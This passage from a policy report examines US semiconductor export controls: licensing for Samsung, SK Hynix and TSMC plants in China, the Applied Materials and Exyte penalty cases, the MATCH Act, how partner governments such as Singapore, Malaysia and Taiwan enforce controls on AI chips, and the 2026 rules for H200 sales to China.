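| Validated end-user status, October 2023 to December 2025 | Yes | Yes, but not with EUV | Yes, at the listed address |
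| Annual license for 2026 | Yes, within quantity limits | No | No |
| License for 2027 | Under negotiation in November 2026 | BIS opposes it | BIS opposes it |

In practice, maintaining and upgrading a plant are hard to separate. If a toolmaker has stopped selling a ten-year-old model, the plant has to replace a worn-out machine with a newer one, which may be faster or more precise. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. The lack of older models may help to explain this, but the companies might also have been buying early in case later licenses were stricter.

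### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

SK Hynix has tested the ban on expansion most directly. It wants to fill an empty cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chipmaking machines stand, at its second plant in Dalian. The company argues that equipping an existing room differs from building a new plant, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

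In return, SK Hynix has offered Washington investment in the United States. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and says it needs revenue from Dalian to help pay for them. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Unnamed people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion, though Commerce had not formally refused. SK Hynix would also need the Treasury to waive its restrictions on American investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting for Commerce to decide.

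Kessler's position follows from what BIS announced in 2025, because installing machines in an empty room adds capacity, no matter who built the room. Solidigm's offer makes the application a question of industrial policy, and Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, expects the White House to settle it. Solidigm says it is still considering locations around the world and has not made a decision.

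SK Hynix was also negotiating its ordinary 2027 license for Dalian in early November. By early December, about four weeks before the current licenses expire, none of the three companies had announced a license for 2027. If BIS issues the new licenses late, the plants will not stop at once, but they will have to use parts they already have in stock.

### How tools and know-how could leave a plant

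American officials worry that Chinese chipmakers could benefit from equipment that a foreign company brought into China lawfully, by getting the machines, the spare parts or the people who know how to use them.

Moving a whole machine is the hardest of these, because a lithography system fills a room and the manufacturer's engineers have to align it after a move. BIS did not accuse Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC of passing on tools when it ended their status. The congressional sponsors of stricter controls are more concerned that Chinese companies such as SMIC buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

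Know-how is easier to move than machines. Thousands of local engineers at Xi'an and Wuxi learn the settings that make a process work, and some later take jobs with Chinese rivals such as the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. An annual license that limits the number of machines doesn't prevent this, although keeping out the newest equipment limits what the staff can learn. Knowledge of DRAM is probably more sensitive for AI than knowledge of NAND, because the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei lacks is made of stacked DRAM.

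In the public enforcement cases, SMIC obtained goods in a more ordinary way, by buying them from Western suppliers that misunderstood how far the US rules reached.

### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

Applied Materials builds ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. SMIC bought 180 tools of various kinds from the company between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no license. On September 25, 2020, BIS notified Applied by letter that it now needed a license to send SMIC certain goods, including implanters, because of the risk of military use. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December, which extended the license requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

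Applied asked for licenses, but it also began supplying SMIC through South Korea, as BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes. Workers in Gloucester partly built the machines for each SMIC order, then the company shipped the unfinished modules, with nearly all the remaining parts, to its South Korean subsidiary, which completed and tested them and sent them to China. Managers had been discussing the plan since spring 2020. The day after BIS's letter, one of them told staff to "go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". Between March 2021 and June 2022, the company sent equipment for 54 implanters this way and tried to send equipment for two more.

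Applied's trade compliance group believed that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign. It used "substantial transformation", a test from customs law that the EAR do not use, and gave much weight to the hours of labor in South Korea. The rule that exempts foreign-made goods with no more than 25 percent controlled US content did not apply either, because BIS concluded that the machines had never become foreign-made. Production had begun in the US, and almost every part had come from there.

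BIS based its reasoning on those facts, so the order does not settle how the rules apply when a company really does build a machine abroad from parts it buys abroad. BIS did not object to Applied's enclosures and loading units for the same implanters, which were made in Asia, shipped from Singapore, and outside the EAR.

Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay the maximum penalty, $252.5 million. BIS (2026) called it the second-highest penalty in its history and said the staff and executives responsible had left the company. Applied must carry out two audits. If it fails to pay or to complete them, BIS can activate a three-year ban on its export privileges.

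BIS treated the breach as a legal error and did not charge Applied with knowingly breaking the rules, but still imposed the maximum fine. One reason may be the amount at stake. Applied had estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, so the fine was about a quarter of that annual loss. Fisher-Owens, a lawyer, told Kharon, a research firm that covers sanctions and export controls, that BIS seems to think large companies ignore small penalties.

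### Exyte and goods already inside China

In January 2026, BIS fined Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip plants, $1.5 million. Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary was helping to build a plant for SMIC in Beijing. BIS found in its *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* that the subsidiary had arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 items to the site between March 2021 and March 2022. The items were worth about $2.85 million and included 450 flowmeters and 352 pressure transmitters.

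None of these items was on the US control list, and a Chinese factory with no ties to a listed company could have bought them without a license. SMIC's Beijing unit needed one because its Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR. The goods did not cross a border, but deliveries between companies inside China count as transfers under the EAR. Exyte's subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realize the law applied.

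Exyte investigated the transactions, disclosed them itself and admitted the conduct. The maximum penalty was at least $5.7 million, twice the value of the goods, so Exyte paid at most about a quarter of it. Self-disclosure probably explains much of the difference from Applied's case, although Exyte's breach was also far smaller.

Two American companies then settled for more than $1.5 million each, the health-care company Solventum in March and Coastal PVA Technology in April. Coastal had no formal export compliance policy when it sold cleaning brushes to SMIC. Fisher-Owens told Kharon that companies outside the US may not realize that re-exports and local transfers are regulated. He also expects Chinese distributors to become less willing to name their customers, because Beijing has told companies to disregard some US sanctions.

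The Exyte case matters for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC because their plants in China use the same sorts of meters, valves and controllers as SMIC's, often from distributors there. Annual licenses control what the allied plants receive, but a distributor may supply both allied plants and Chinese chipmakers from the same warehouse.

### How the three countries' tool controls differ

The United States restricts exports of certain types of chipmaking tools, as well as tool sales to plants that make advanced chips and to companies on the Entity List. It also restricts the help that American citizens and companies may give. The Netherlands and Japan mainly control types of machine. Their lists do not name China, but in practice Chinese buyers are the ones who fail to get licenses.

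The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it extended the controls to the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light than EUV. Advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, print finer lines by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Washington had claimed control over two older immersion models, ASML's 1970i and 1980i, and the Dutch took over licensing for them in September 2024, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

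When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands. It relied on the two governments to keep their own controls close to the American ones.

The widest gap between US and allied controls is in servicing. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from maintaining machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, even if their governments would no longer license the sale of the same machine. Chinese plants have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, more than double the number at the end of 2023, and controls on new sales alone would not cover these.

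### What the MATCH Act would demand

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would write controls on chipmaking tools into law and give allies a deadline to match them. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the two main parts of the bill as introduced.

The bill would ban the export of DUV immersion machines to any buyer in China. An earlier draft also banned a type of low-temperature etching machine, but the sponsors dropped that ban. The bill would also put special limits on five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC and the foundry Hua Hong. The government would by default deny licenses for equipment, parts and service bound for any of their plants, subsidiaries or affiliates. A subsidiary that SMIC set up next year would be covered without being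 listed separately.

A ban that applies to any buyer in China would also affect Samsung and SK Hynix, whose plants there use immersion machines, unless the final text exempts them.

The Senate version of the bill would give the administration 150 days after it becomes law to persuade governments such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt comparable controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), Commerce would then have to restrict foreign toolmakers directly if diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially harm national security. These conditions leave the administration some room to decide that diplomacy is not yet exhausted. The House version would allow 240 days and bar the administration from accepting allied rules that are weaker in practice.

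Both versions therefore allow up to about eight months. If President Trump signed the bill in late December, the 150 days would end in May 2027 and the 240 days in August.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act 36 to 8 in April. Eastland reported that on December 3 congressional leaders cleared it and the Chip Security Act for the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet published the final text.

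Earlier drafts would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed the final version to allow servicing with US permission. How much this helps ASML depends on how the Commerce Department would judge the applications. According to Zhang, the Senate proposal already required a license for servicing, with a policy of denial. If that policy survives, the change may make little practical difference.

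### The case for alignment

Applied's internal messages provide some of the best evidence for the bill. In January 2021, while the company waited for licenses, a manager wrote that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". Applied believed that foreign rivals could quickly supply most of what it sold to SMIC. If they had, the American control would have shifted revenue to them without depriving SMIC of much. Common rules would remove both that problem and the temptation to get around the licenses.

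SMIC uses immersion machines to make Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processors by exposing the same layer several times, where EUV machines need fewer exposures. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that only about 40 percent of the chips made this way work, compared with a usual 80 percent. SMIC therefore needs more machines and more maintenance for each working chip. Because it already has a large stock of machines, a ban on servicing them would hurt it sooner than a ban on new sales.

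### Allied objections

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. A week earlier, Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen had said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, also raised serious concerns. Their objection is about who decides what a Dutch company may sell, and they can make it without denying that SMIC's progress is a risk.

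The Dutch also have a commercial interest in ASML's sales to China. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk, but that was in October, when the bill would also have barred service. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead.

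ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Much of that growth came while ASML was selling heavily to China, so keeping sales open has not stopped Chinese companies from building competing machines. A ban would still give them customers who now prefer ASML.

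Cutting off service could even spread know-how. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the servicing work would probably go to a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

The ban on immersion machines would also affect much more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Restricting service only at plants that make advanced chips would avoid most of this harm while still affecting the machines SMIC already has. But Congress has apparently eased the limits on service and kept the countrywide ban on sales.

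Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, objects that a fixed standard would take leverage away from the president. It cites the Dutch decision of 2024 as proof that flexible pressure works. That example also supports the bill's sponsors, because the Dutch acted after Washington had claimed control over the two machines. The sponsors want to make the same kind of threat, but with a deadline. Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, but Congress may have voted by then.

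## What partner governments can enforce under their own law

US export rules bind companies almost everywhere, but they do not bind foreign police, customs officers or courts. If a trader in Kuala Lumpur sends AI servers to Shenzhen without the required US license, the trader has broken American law, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cut the trader off from American goods. But a Malaysian customs officer can hold the servers only if the shipment also breaks Malaysian law. American prosecutors seeking the trader's extradition face a similar limit, because extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

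Most governments build their export laws on lists they have agreed with others. The main list for electronics comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members include the US, most of its allies and Russia. According to CSIS, every member has to consent to an addition, additions can usually be made only once a year, and a new item can take up to three years to add. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out controls directed at a single state. The US chip controls are aimed mainly at China and cover items that are not on the shared lists. A partner government that wants to stop the same shipments therefore has to write its own rule or prosecute the conduct as an ordinary crime, such as fraud.

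### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers goods that meet the technical descriptions on a government list, which follows the multilateral export control regimes. In their *Joint Advisory* (2025), Singapore Customs and the trade ministry told companies to take other countries' export controls into account and warned that the government would act against anyone who used fraud to evade them. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told Parliament that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

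To bring a fraud case, Singaporean police need a false statement made in Singapore. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that anyone who lied there about the final destination of servers had committed an offense under local law. The first three defendants faced up to 20 years in prison, according to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*. The victim is the server maker, which might have refused to sell if it had known the truth. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone needed an American license.

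US export controls still help these prosecutions indirectly by giving suppliers a reason to ask buyers for a written promise about the end user. A Singaporean company that made no such promise and openly sent the servers it bought to China might violate US law without defrauding anyone in Singapore.

To prove fraud, the police have to show what the buyer told the supplier, and that evidence is in the supplier's files, often in the United States. They may also need records from Malaysia or beyond to find out where the servers went next. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. That inquiry began with an anonymous tip, and police searched 22 locations before they brought the first charges.

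Many of the chips that appear in Singapore's trade figures never enter the country. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect goods that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia, even if a company in Singapore pays for them. However, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knows exactly how data centers within Singapore deploy their chips.

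Wong offered in November 2026 to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. A week later he said the two governments were working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The joint inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025 is an obvious model. Such a mechanism would let Singapore help without making American controls part of its own law. But BIS agents on such a visit are there with Singapore's permission, and without local officers they cannot seize a server or force a witness to answer.

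### Malaysia

Malaysia requires a permit to export advanced American chips or move them through the country to another destination, but not to import them. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) introduced the requirement on July 14, 2025. Malaysian officials can pursue a Malaysian company that re-exports these chips without a permit, regardless of whether the US acts.

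The permit has a weak point in its legal basis. Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list, and requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect misuse. The ministry says all exports of these chips need a permit, but a trader could argue that section 12 doesn't cover a sale that raises no suspicion. A defendant might also dispute the words "of US origin", since TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Putting the chips on the control list by their performance would remove both arguments. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* described the permit as a way to close gaps while the ministry reviewed whether to add the chips to the list.

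Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport on October 15, 2026, according to Outlook India. The exporter had allegedly declared them as electronic components bound for another Asian country. Officials linked the shipment to a suspected syndicate behind five attempts, including one in June that led to the seizure of 72 servers. If each server held eight chips, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips. That is small compared with the orders in the Megaspeed records, but the seizures show that local officers can act without waiting for an American case.

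The Malaysian government knows much less about chips entering the country. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, data centers do not have to disclose their end users. Industry sources estimated that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, so in some cases an American supplier may know more about a Malaysian data center's customers than the Malaysian government does.

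Malaysia's official position shifted quickly in November 2026. On November 10, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry announced the customs checks on Speedmatrix's chips. On November 18, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially set out its requirements.

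A planned Malaysian law would fill part of the gap. Data center operators would have to disclose their locations, electricity use, AI chip imports and largest cloud customers, according to The Business Times. Johari has since said that operators would have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. The Digital Ministry, which is drafting the law, expects to put it to Parliament in 2027, The Jakarta Post reported. The US deadline for data centers that serve Chinese companies falls in February, so operators may have to give Washington this information before Malaysia can require it.

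Electricity use would help inspectors check whether a data center still has the servers it imported. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a data center that had imported 1,000 of these servers and kept them busy would use around 10 megawatts before cooling. If its electricity bills showed an average of only two megawatts, an inspector would have a reason to ask where the servers were. They might be sitting idle until the data center finds customers, but an inspector could visit to check.

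The table traces one hypothetical batch of H100 servers through the two countries. The batch is large enough to exceed the US limit on Chinese remote access, and none of the companies has an American parent.

| Event | Local law | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore company falsely promises a server maker that it will use the servers itself | Fraud in Singapore | Strong evidence of intent if the servers later go to China |
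| It sells them to a Malaysian company | No import permit in Malaysia | License needed since November 2026 |
| The Malaysian company rents them all to a Chinese company | No permit | License needed since November 2026 |
| The Malaysian company ships them to China | Malaysian permit needed since July 2025 | License needed since October 2022 |
| Or it ships them to Indonesia, and a buyer there sends them to China | Malaysian permit for the first shipment only | Licenses needed for both shipments |

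### Taiwan

Taiwan has gone further than Singapore or Malaysia. It requires export permits for "strategic high-tech commodities" and keeps a separate list of foreign companies and organizations to which such exports need government approval. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the foundry SMIC to that list. A Taiwanese company that sends either of them controlled goods without approval now breaks Taiwanese law as well as American law, so local prosecutors do not have to prove that someone lied to a supplier.

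The list of names would not have caught everything, since the buyer in the Keelung case, Flying Tiger, was Taiwanese and its papers named a data center in Taiwan. The general permit requirement did more, because it led customs officials to the false documents. The main charges are still breach of trust and forgery, which concern deceiving the suppliers and falsifying papers rather than the export itself. Singapore's approach is similar, though Taiwan has more export law to work with.

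CSIS also notes that Taiwan restricts its citizens and companies from supporting China's chip industry through rules outside its export control system. These rules can cover engineers and investments that never pass through customs.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan controls exports under the 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) describes controls on listed items and "catch-all" controls on others, both meant to keep technology from countries that develop weapons. CSIS found that Japan's list of foreign end users contains only bodies involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so a Chinese cloud company that trains chatbots would not belong on it.

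Japan has since tightened its rules. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, counts four rounds in less than three years, beginning with chipmaking tools in July 2023. They include a 2026 rule on field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. These can run AI models, but they are not the processors in most AI data centers. When CSIS compared the allies in early 2025, neither Japan nor South Korea had a control on advanced chips that applied to all of China. This helps explain why the defendants in the Taiwanese case might have thought it useful to route servers through a company in Japan.

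South Korea matters mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korea has often used a law against leaking industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, according to an industry report that CSIS cites. That law protects the competitiveness of Korean industry, so it gives the government less reason to block sales of finished memory, which earn Korean companies money. The US foreign direct product rule covers those sales, but BIS has left open an exemption for South Korea if it adopts equivalent controls.

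### Powers that allies have but rarely use

CSIS compared US export laws with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Allies generally lack an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule and have either no Entity List or a much narrower one. The EU and its members have to use sanctions powers to target particular companies. In early 2025, CSIS found that no ally had publicly restricted exports to Chinese AI and chip companies by name, but Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC a few months later.

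Allies can put advanced chips on their own control lists without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement. An EU regulation lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands relied on it to control chipmaking tools in 2023. Japan controlled such tools under its 1949 act. India's list already covers chips and computers above certain performance thresholds, according to Outlook India. CSIS concluded that missing legal powers do not fully explain why allies have not matched the American controls, and that enforcement capacity and willingness also matter.

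Even a well-written national control list usually stops applying once goods have left the country or if a company makes them elsewhere, a limit that American rules avoid. When Japan tightened licensing in 2019 for three kinds of chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Malaysia could face the same problem with chips. It can refuse a permit for a shipment to Shenzhen, but if it approves one to Jakarta, its law gives it little control over any resale.

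A government's willingness also affects how strictly it applies its controls. BIS presumes it will deny licenses for many Chinese buyers, which makes a license requirement close to a ban. Japan's 2023 tool controls carried no such presumption, according to a Reuters report that CSIS cites. Two countries can therefore list the same item and reach different decisions about the same customer.

### The dispute over information

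Singapore has complained most openly about a lack of help. The US Justice Department and the FBI have left its requests largely unanswered, and its home affairs ministry said in November 2026 that Super Micro had given only "limited cooperation" to the inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies. Wong later said that Singapore had asked for information and "not all of it was forthcoming".

Super Micro disputes this account. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* reports the company as saying that it had engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since the Singaporean inquiry covers several companies and servers can reach a buyer through a distributor. Singapore's police would need Super Micro's sales records to check, and they say they have not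 received enough.

The US agencies have said little. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the Justice Department referred questions to its March statement on the Super Micro arrests and that the FBI did not reply. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, declined to speculate about the reasons. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, she said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. One such reason is to protect a criminal case, because records shared with another government can reach suspects or defense lawyers. This does not easily explain why Washington had told Singapore nothing about possible local links to the March indictment by April, when the charges were already public, though there may have been no such links.

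Singapore and Malaysia also describe their exchanges differently. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked both the US and Malaysia for information about servers that had gone to Malaysia. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that his country had received no formal request from Singapore or the US about the alleged movement of Megaspeed's chips. The 2025 request may have concerned only the Aperia case, or it may have passed between police forces and not counted as formal. Either way, it apparently did not lead Malaysia to investigate Speedmatrix.

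On November 30 Johari urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, and the next day he told Malaysia's Parliament that he had asked the US government for a list. He argued that Malaysia could not enforce the new rules without knowing who was importing the chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* adds that officials want to enter the buyers in a public registry and monitor whether they ship the equipment elsewhere.

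Johari's complaint is only partly convincing. Reporters traced Megaspeed's purchases through Malaysian trade records, so the government could have learned a good deal from its own customs data. But importers can describe servers vaguely or falsely. Nvidia's records would help expose such descriptions, though Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and may not know the final buyer.

The US government will soon hold better records than either. The license applications and monthly reports that BIS has required since November 19, 2026 should together show who receives nearly every lawful shipment to Malaysia. The US export control statute protects license information from public disclosure, so BIS might be reluctant to supply names for a public registry. It could more easily share them with Malaysian customs in confidence. Records of sales before November would still have to come from Nvidia, Dell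 and the other suppliers.

### Sovereignty and trade with China

The Malaysian government has to defend its cooperation at home. In October 2025 it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with Washington. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions "cooperating on export controls". The agreement itself apparently goes further. Hector (2025), a blog critical of it, quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US".

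The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025) reported the defense by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry that the agreement protected jobs and exports from American tariffs and left Malaysia's sovereignty intact. In a published Q&A, the ministry said that under the neighboring Article 5.1, which concerns American trade measures against third countries, Malaysia would act under its own law and only after discussion. That is a reasonable reading of a promise to consult, but "align" is harder to read that way because it describes a result.

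Malaysia's government has so far treated American rules as a condition of buying American chips, not as Malaysian law. Johari told operators that they must follow US rules to use those chips, while his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told Parliament that Malaysia would investigate re-exports under its own law, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. An opposition member asked whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner, if Washington did. Trade with China was 541.9 billion ringgit in 2025, or 17.7 percent of Malaysia's total. Trade with the US was 325 billion ringgit in 2024, including 200 billion in Malaysian exports, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*.

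On December 1 Anwar said Malaysia would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips there for their own markets. This position leaves room for cooperation against smuggling, because Malaysia can accept Chinese factories and still punish the use of false export papers. It would conflict with a US demand to keep Chinese companies out of Malaysian data centers altogether, but the November rule makes no such demand.

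Singapore has a similar interest in staying open to both the United States and China. Chen argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that the new restrictions may trouble relations with Washington more than tariffs do, because they are motivated by security rather than revenue. David Black, head of the advisory firm BlackBox Research, told The Straits Times that a total ban on chip exports would push partners toward Beijing. That risk is limited for AI chips, since Huawei cannot supply comparable processors in large numbers. It is more serious for cooperation on enforcement, because American investigators need Malaysian customs officers and Singaporean police whether or not their governments can buy chips elsewhere.

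### What shared enforcement would need

Partner countries need not copy the American rules, but each needs an offense that covers the movement of the chips. Taiwan and Malaysia have permit rules that make unauthorized exports an offense under local law. Singapore could require a permit for chips above the American performance thresholds, which would let its police act without proving that someone deceived a supplier. The requirement would miss sales that a Singaporean company arranges between two other countries, unless it also covered brokers.

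Investigators also need to know about a shipment before it leaves. If Malaysia grants a permit for servers going to Indonesia, it could notify Indonesian customs and BIS, which could check whether the buyer exists and whether the servers arrive. Today a false destination often goes undetected because nobody in the named country expects the goods. Nvidia's location software could also alert investigators, since a rack that should be in Johor but stopped reporting its location would justify an inspection.

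Tips and evidence need separate channels because customs officers can act on a phone call, but a prosecutor in Singapore needs invoices, emails and witnesses that a court will accept. The US could set a time limit for answering requests for evidence and say when it is withholding records to protect its own case. Companies would also need a safe way to report. Royce Tan, the MBSB Research analyst, suggested a confidential system that would let the Malaysian authorities identify affected data centers without exposing commercially sensitive information.

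Partner governments also need a reason to fund enforcement. They have some incentive because BIS considers their cooperation when it decides license applications. But BIS placed Singapore and Malaysia under the same license requirement as Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, even though Singapore had been prosecuting server fraud since February 2025 and Malaysia had required export permits since July 2025. If BIS published a standard for leaving that group, governments would know how their companies would benefit from a new customs unit or disclosure law.

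## How supply chains that join the US and China are changing

The United States asks Singapore and Malaysia to help keep restricted chips out of China, but it also licenses some of those chips for sale there. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Few of them arrived, largely because the Chinese government held them back. Both governments now restrict trade between the two countries, and a company in Japan or South Korea can break one country's law by obeying the other's.

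### Which chips qualify

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming denial for every license to export advanced chips to China. It now reviews an application case by case when American customers can already buy the chip, its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000, and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

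| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a company ships the chips to China directly from Taiwan, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for Shenzhen than for a data center of its own in Malaysia. This is odd as security policy, because American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China. But sending the chips through the United States lets the US government have them tested and collect a duty.

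### What the exporter has to certify

The exporter may send China and Macau no more than half of what it has sold at home:

TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the US

The formula counts the same model of chip on both sides, so it in effect caps the number of units. If Nvidia had delivered 1.6 million H200s to American customers, it could send 800,000 to China. The American total runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application, so an older chip has a higher cap than a new one. If the cap applied to all 879,000 approved chips, Nvidia and AMD would need to have sold at least 1.76 million H200s and MI325Xs in the US to ship them all.

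The exporter must also certify that its Chinese orders will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that they will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. BIS can check the first guarantee against order books, but the second is harder to check because it depends on what the foundry would otherwise have made. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes. If demand for Blackwell exceeds supply, every new wafer of H200s arguably displaces an American order, and Nvidia could safely certify only the chips it already had. *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (RTTNews, 2026) reported that Nvidia was restarting production. The rule does not explain how BIS will judge the second guarantee.

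The chips also may not go to military users or companies on the Entity List, and the buyer must screen its cloud customers so that such parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS receives a list of the planned remote users that are from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the weights of models trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

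According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that BIS can do little to check these promises once the chips are in China.

Finally, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. This guards against a mislabeled Blackwell chip but not against diversion after delivery. BIS expected the policy to bring about 100 more applications a year and a total of 28.3 more hours of paperwork. That is 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to describe a Chinese customer's security and arrange the tests.

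### The 25 percent duty

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed with President Trump to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. In December the president raised the share to 25 percent for the H200. These deals raised legal questions because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

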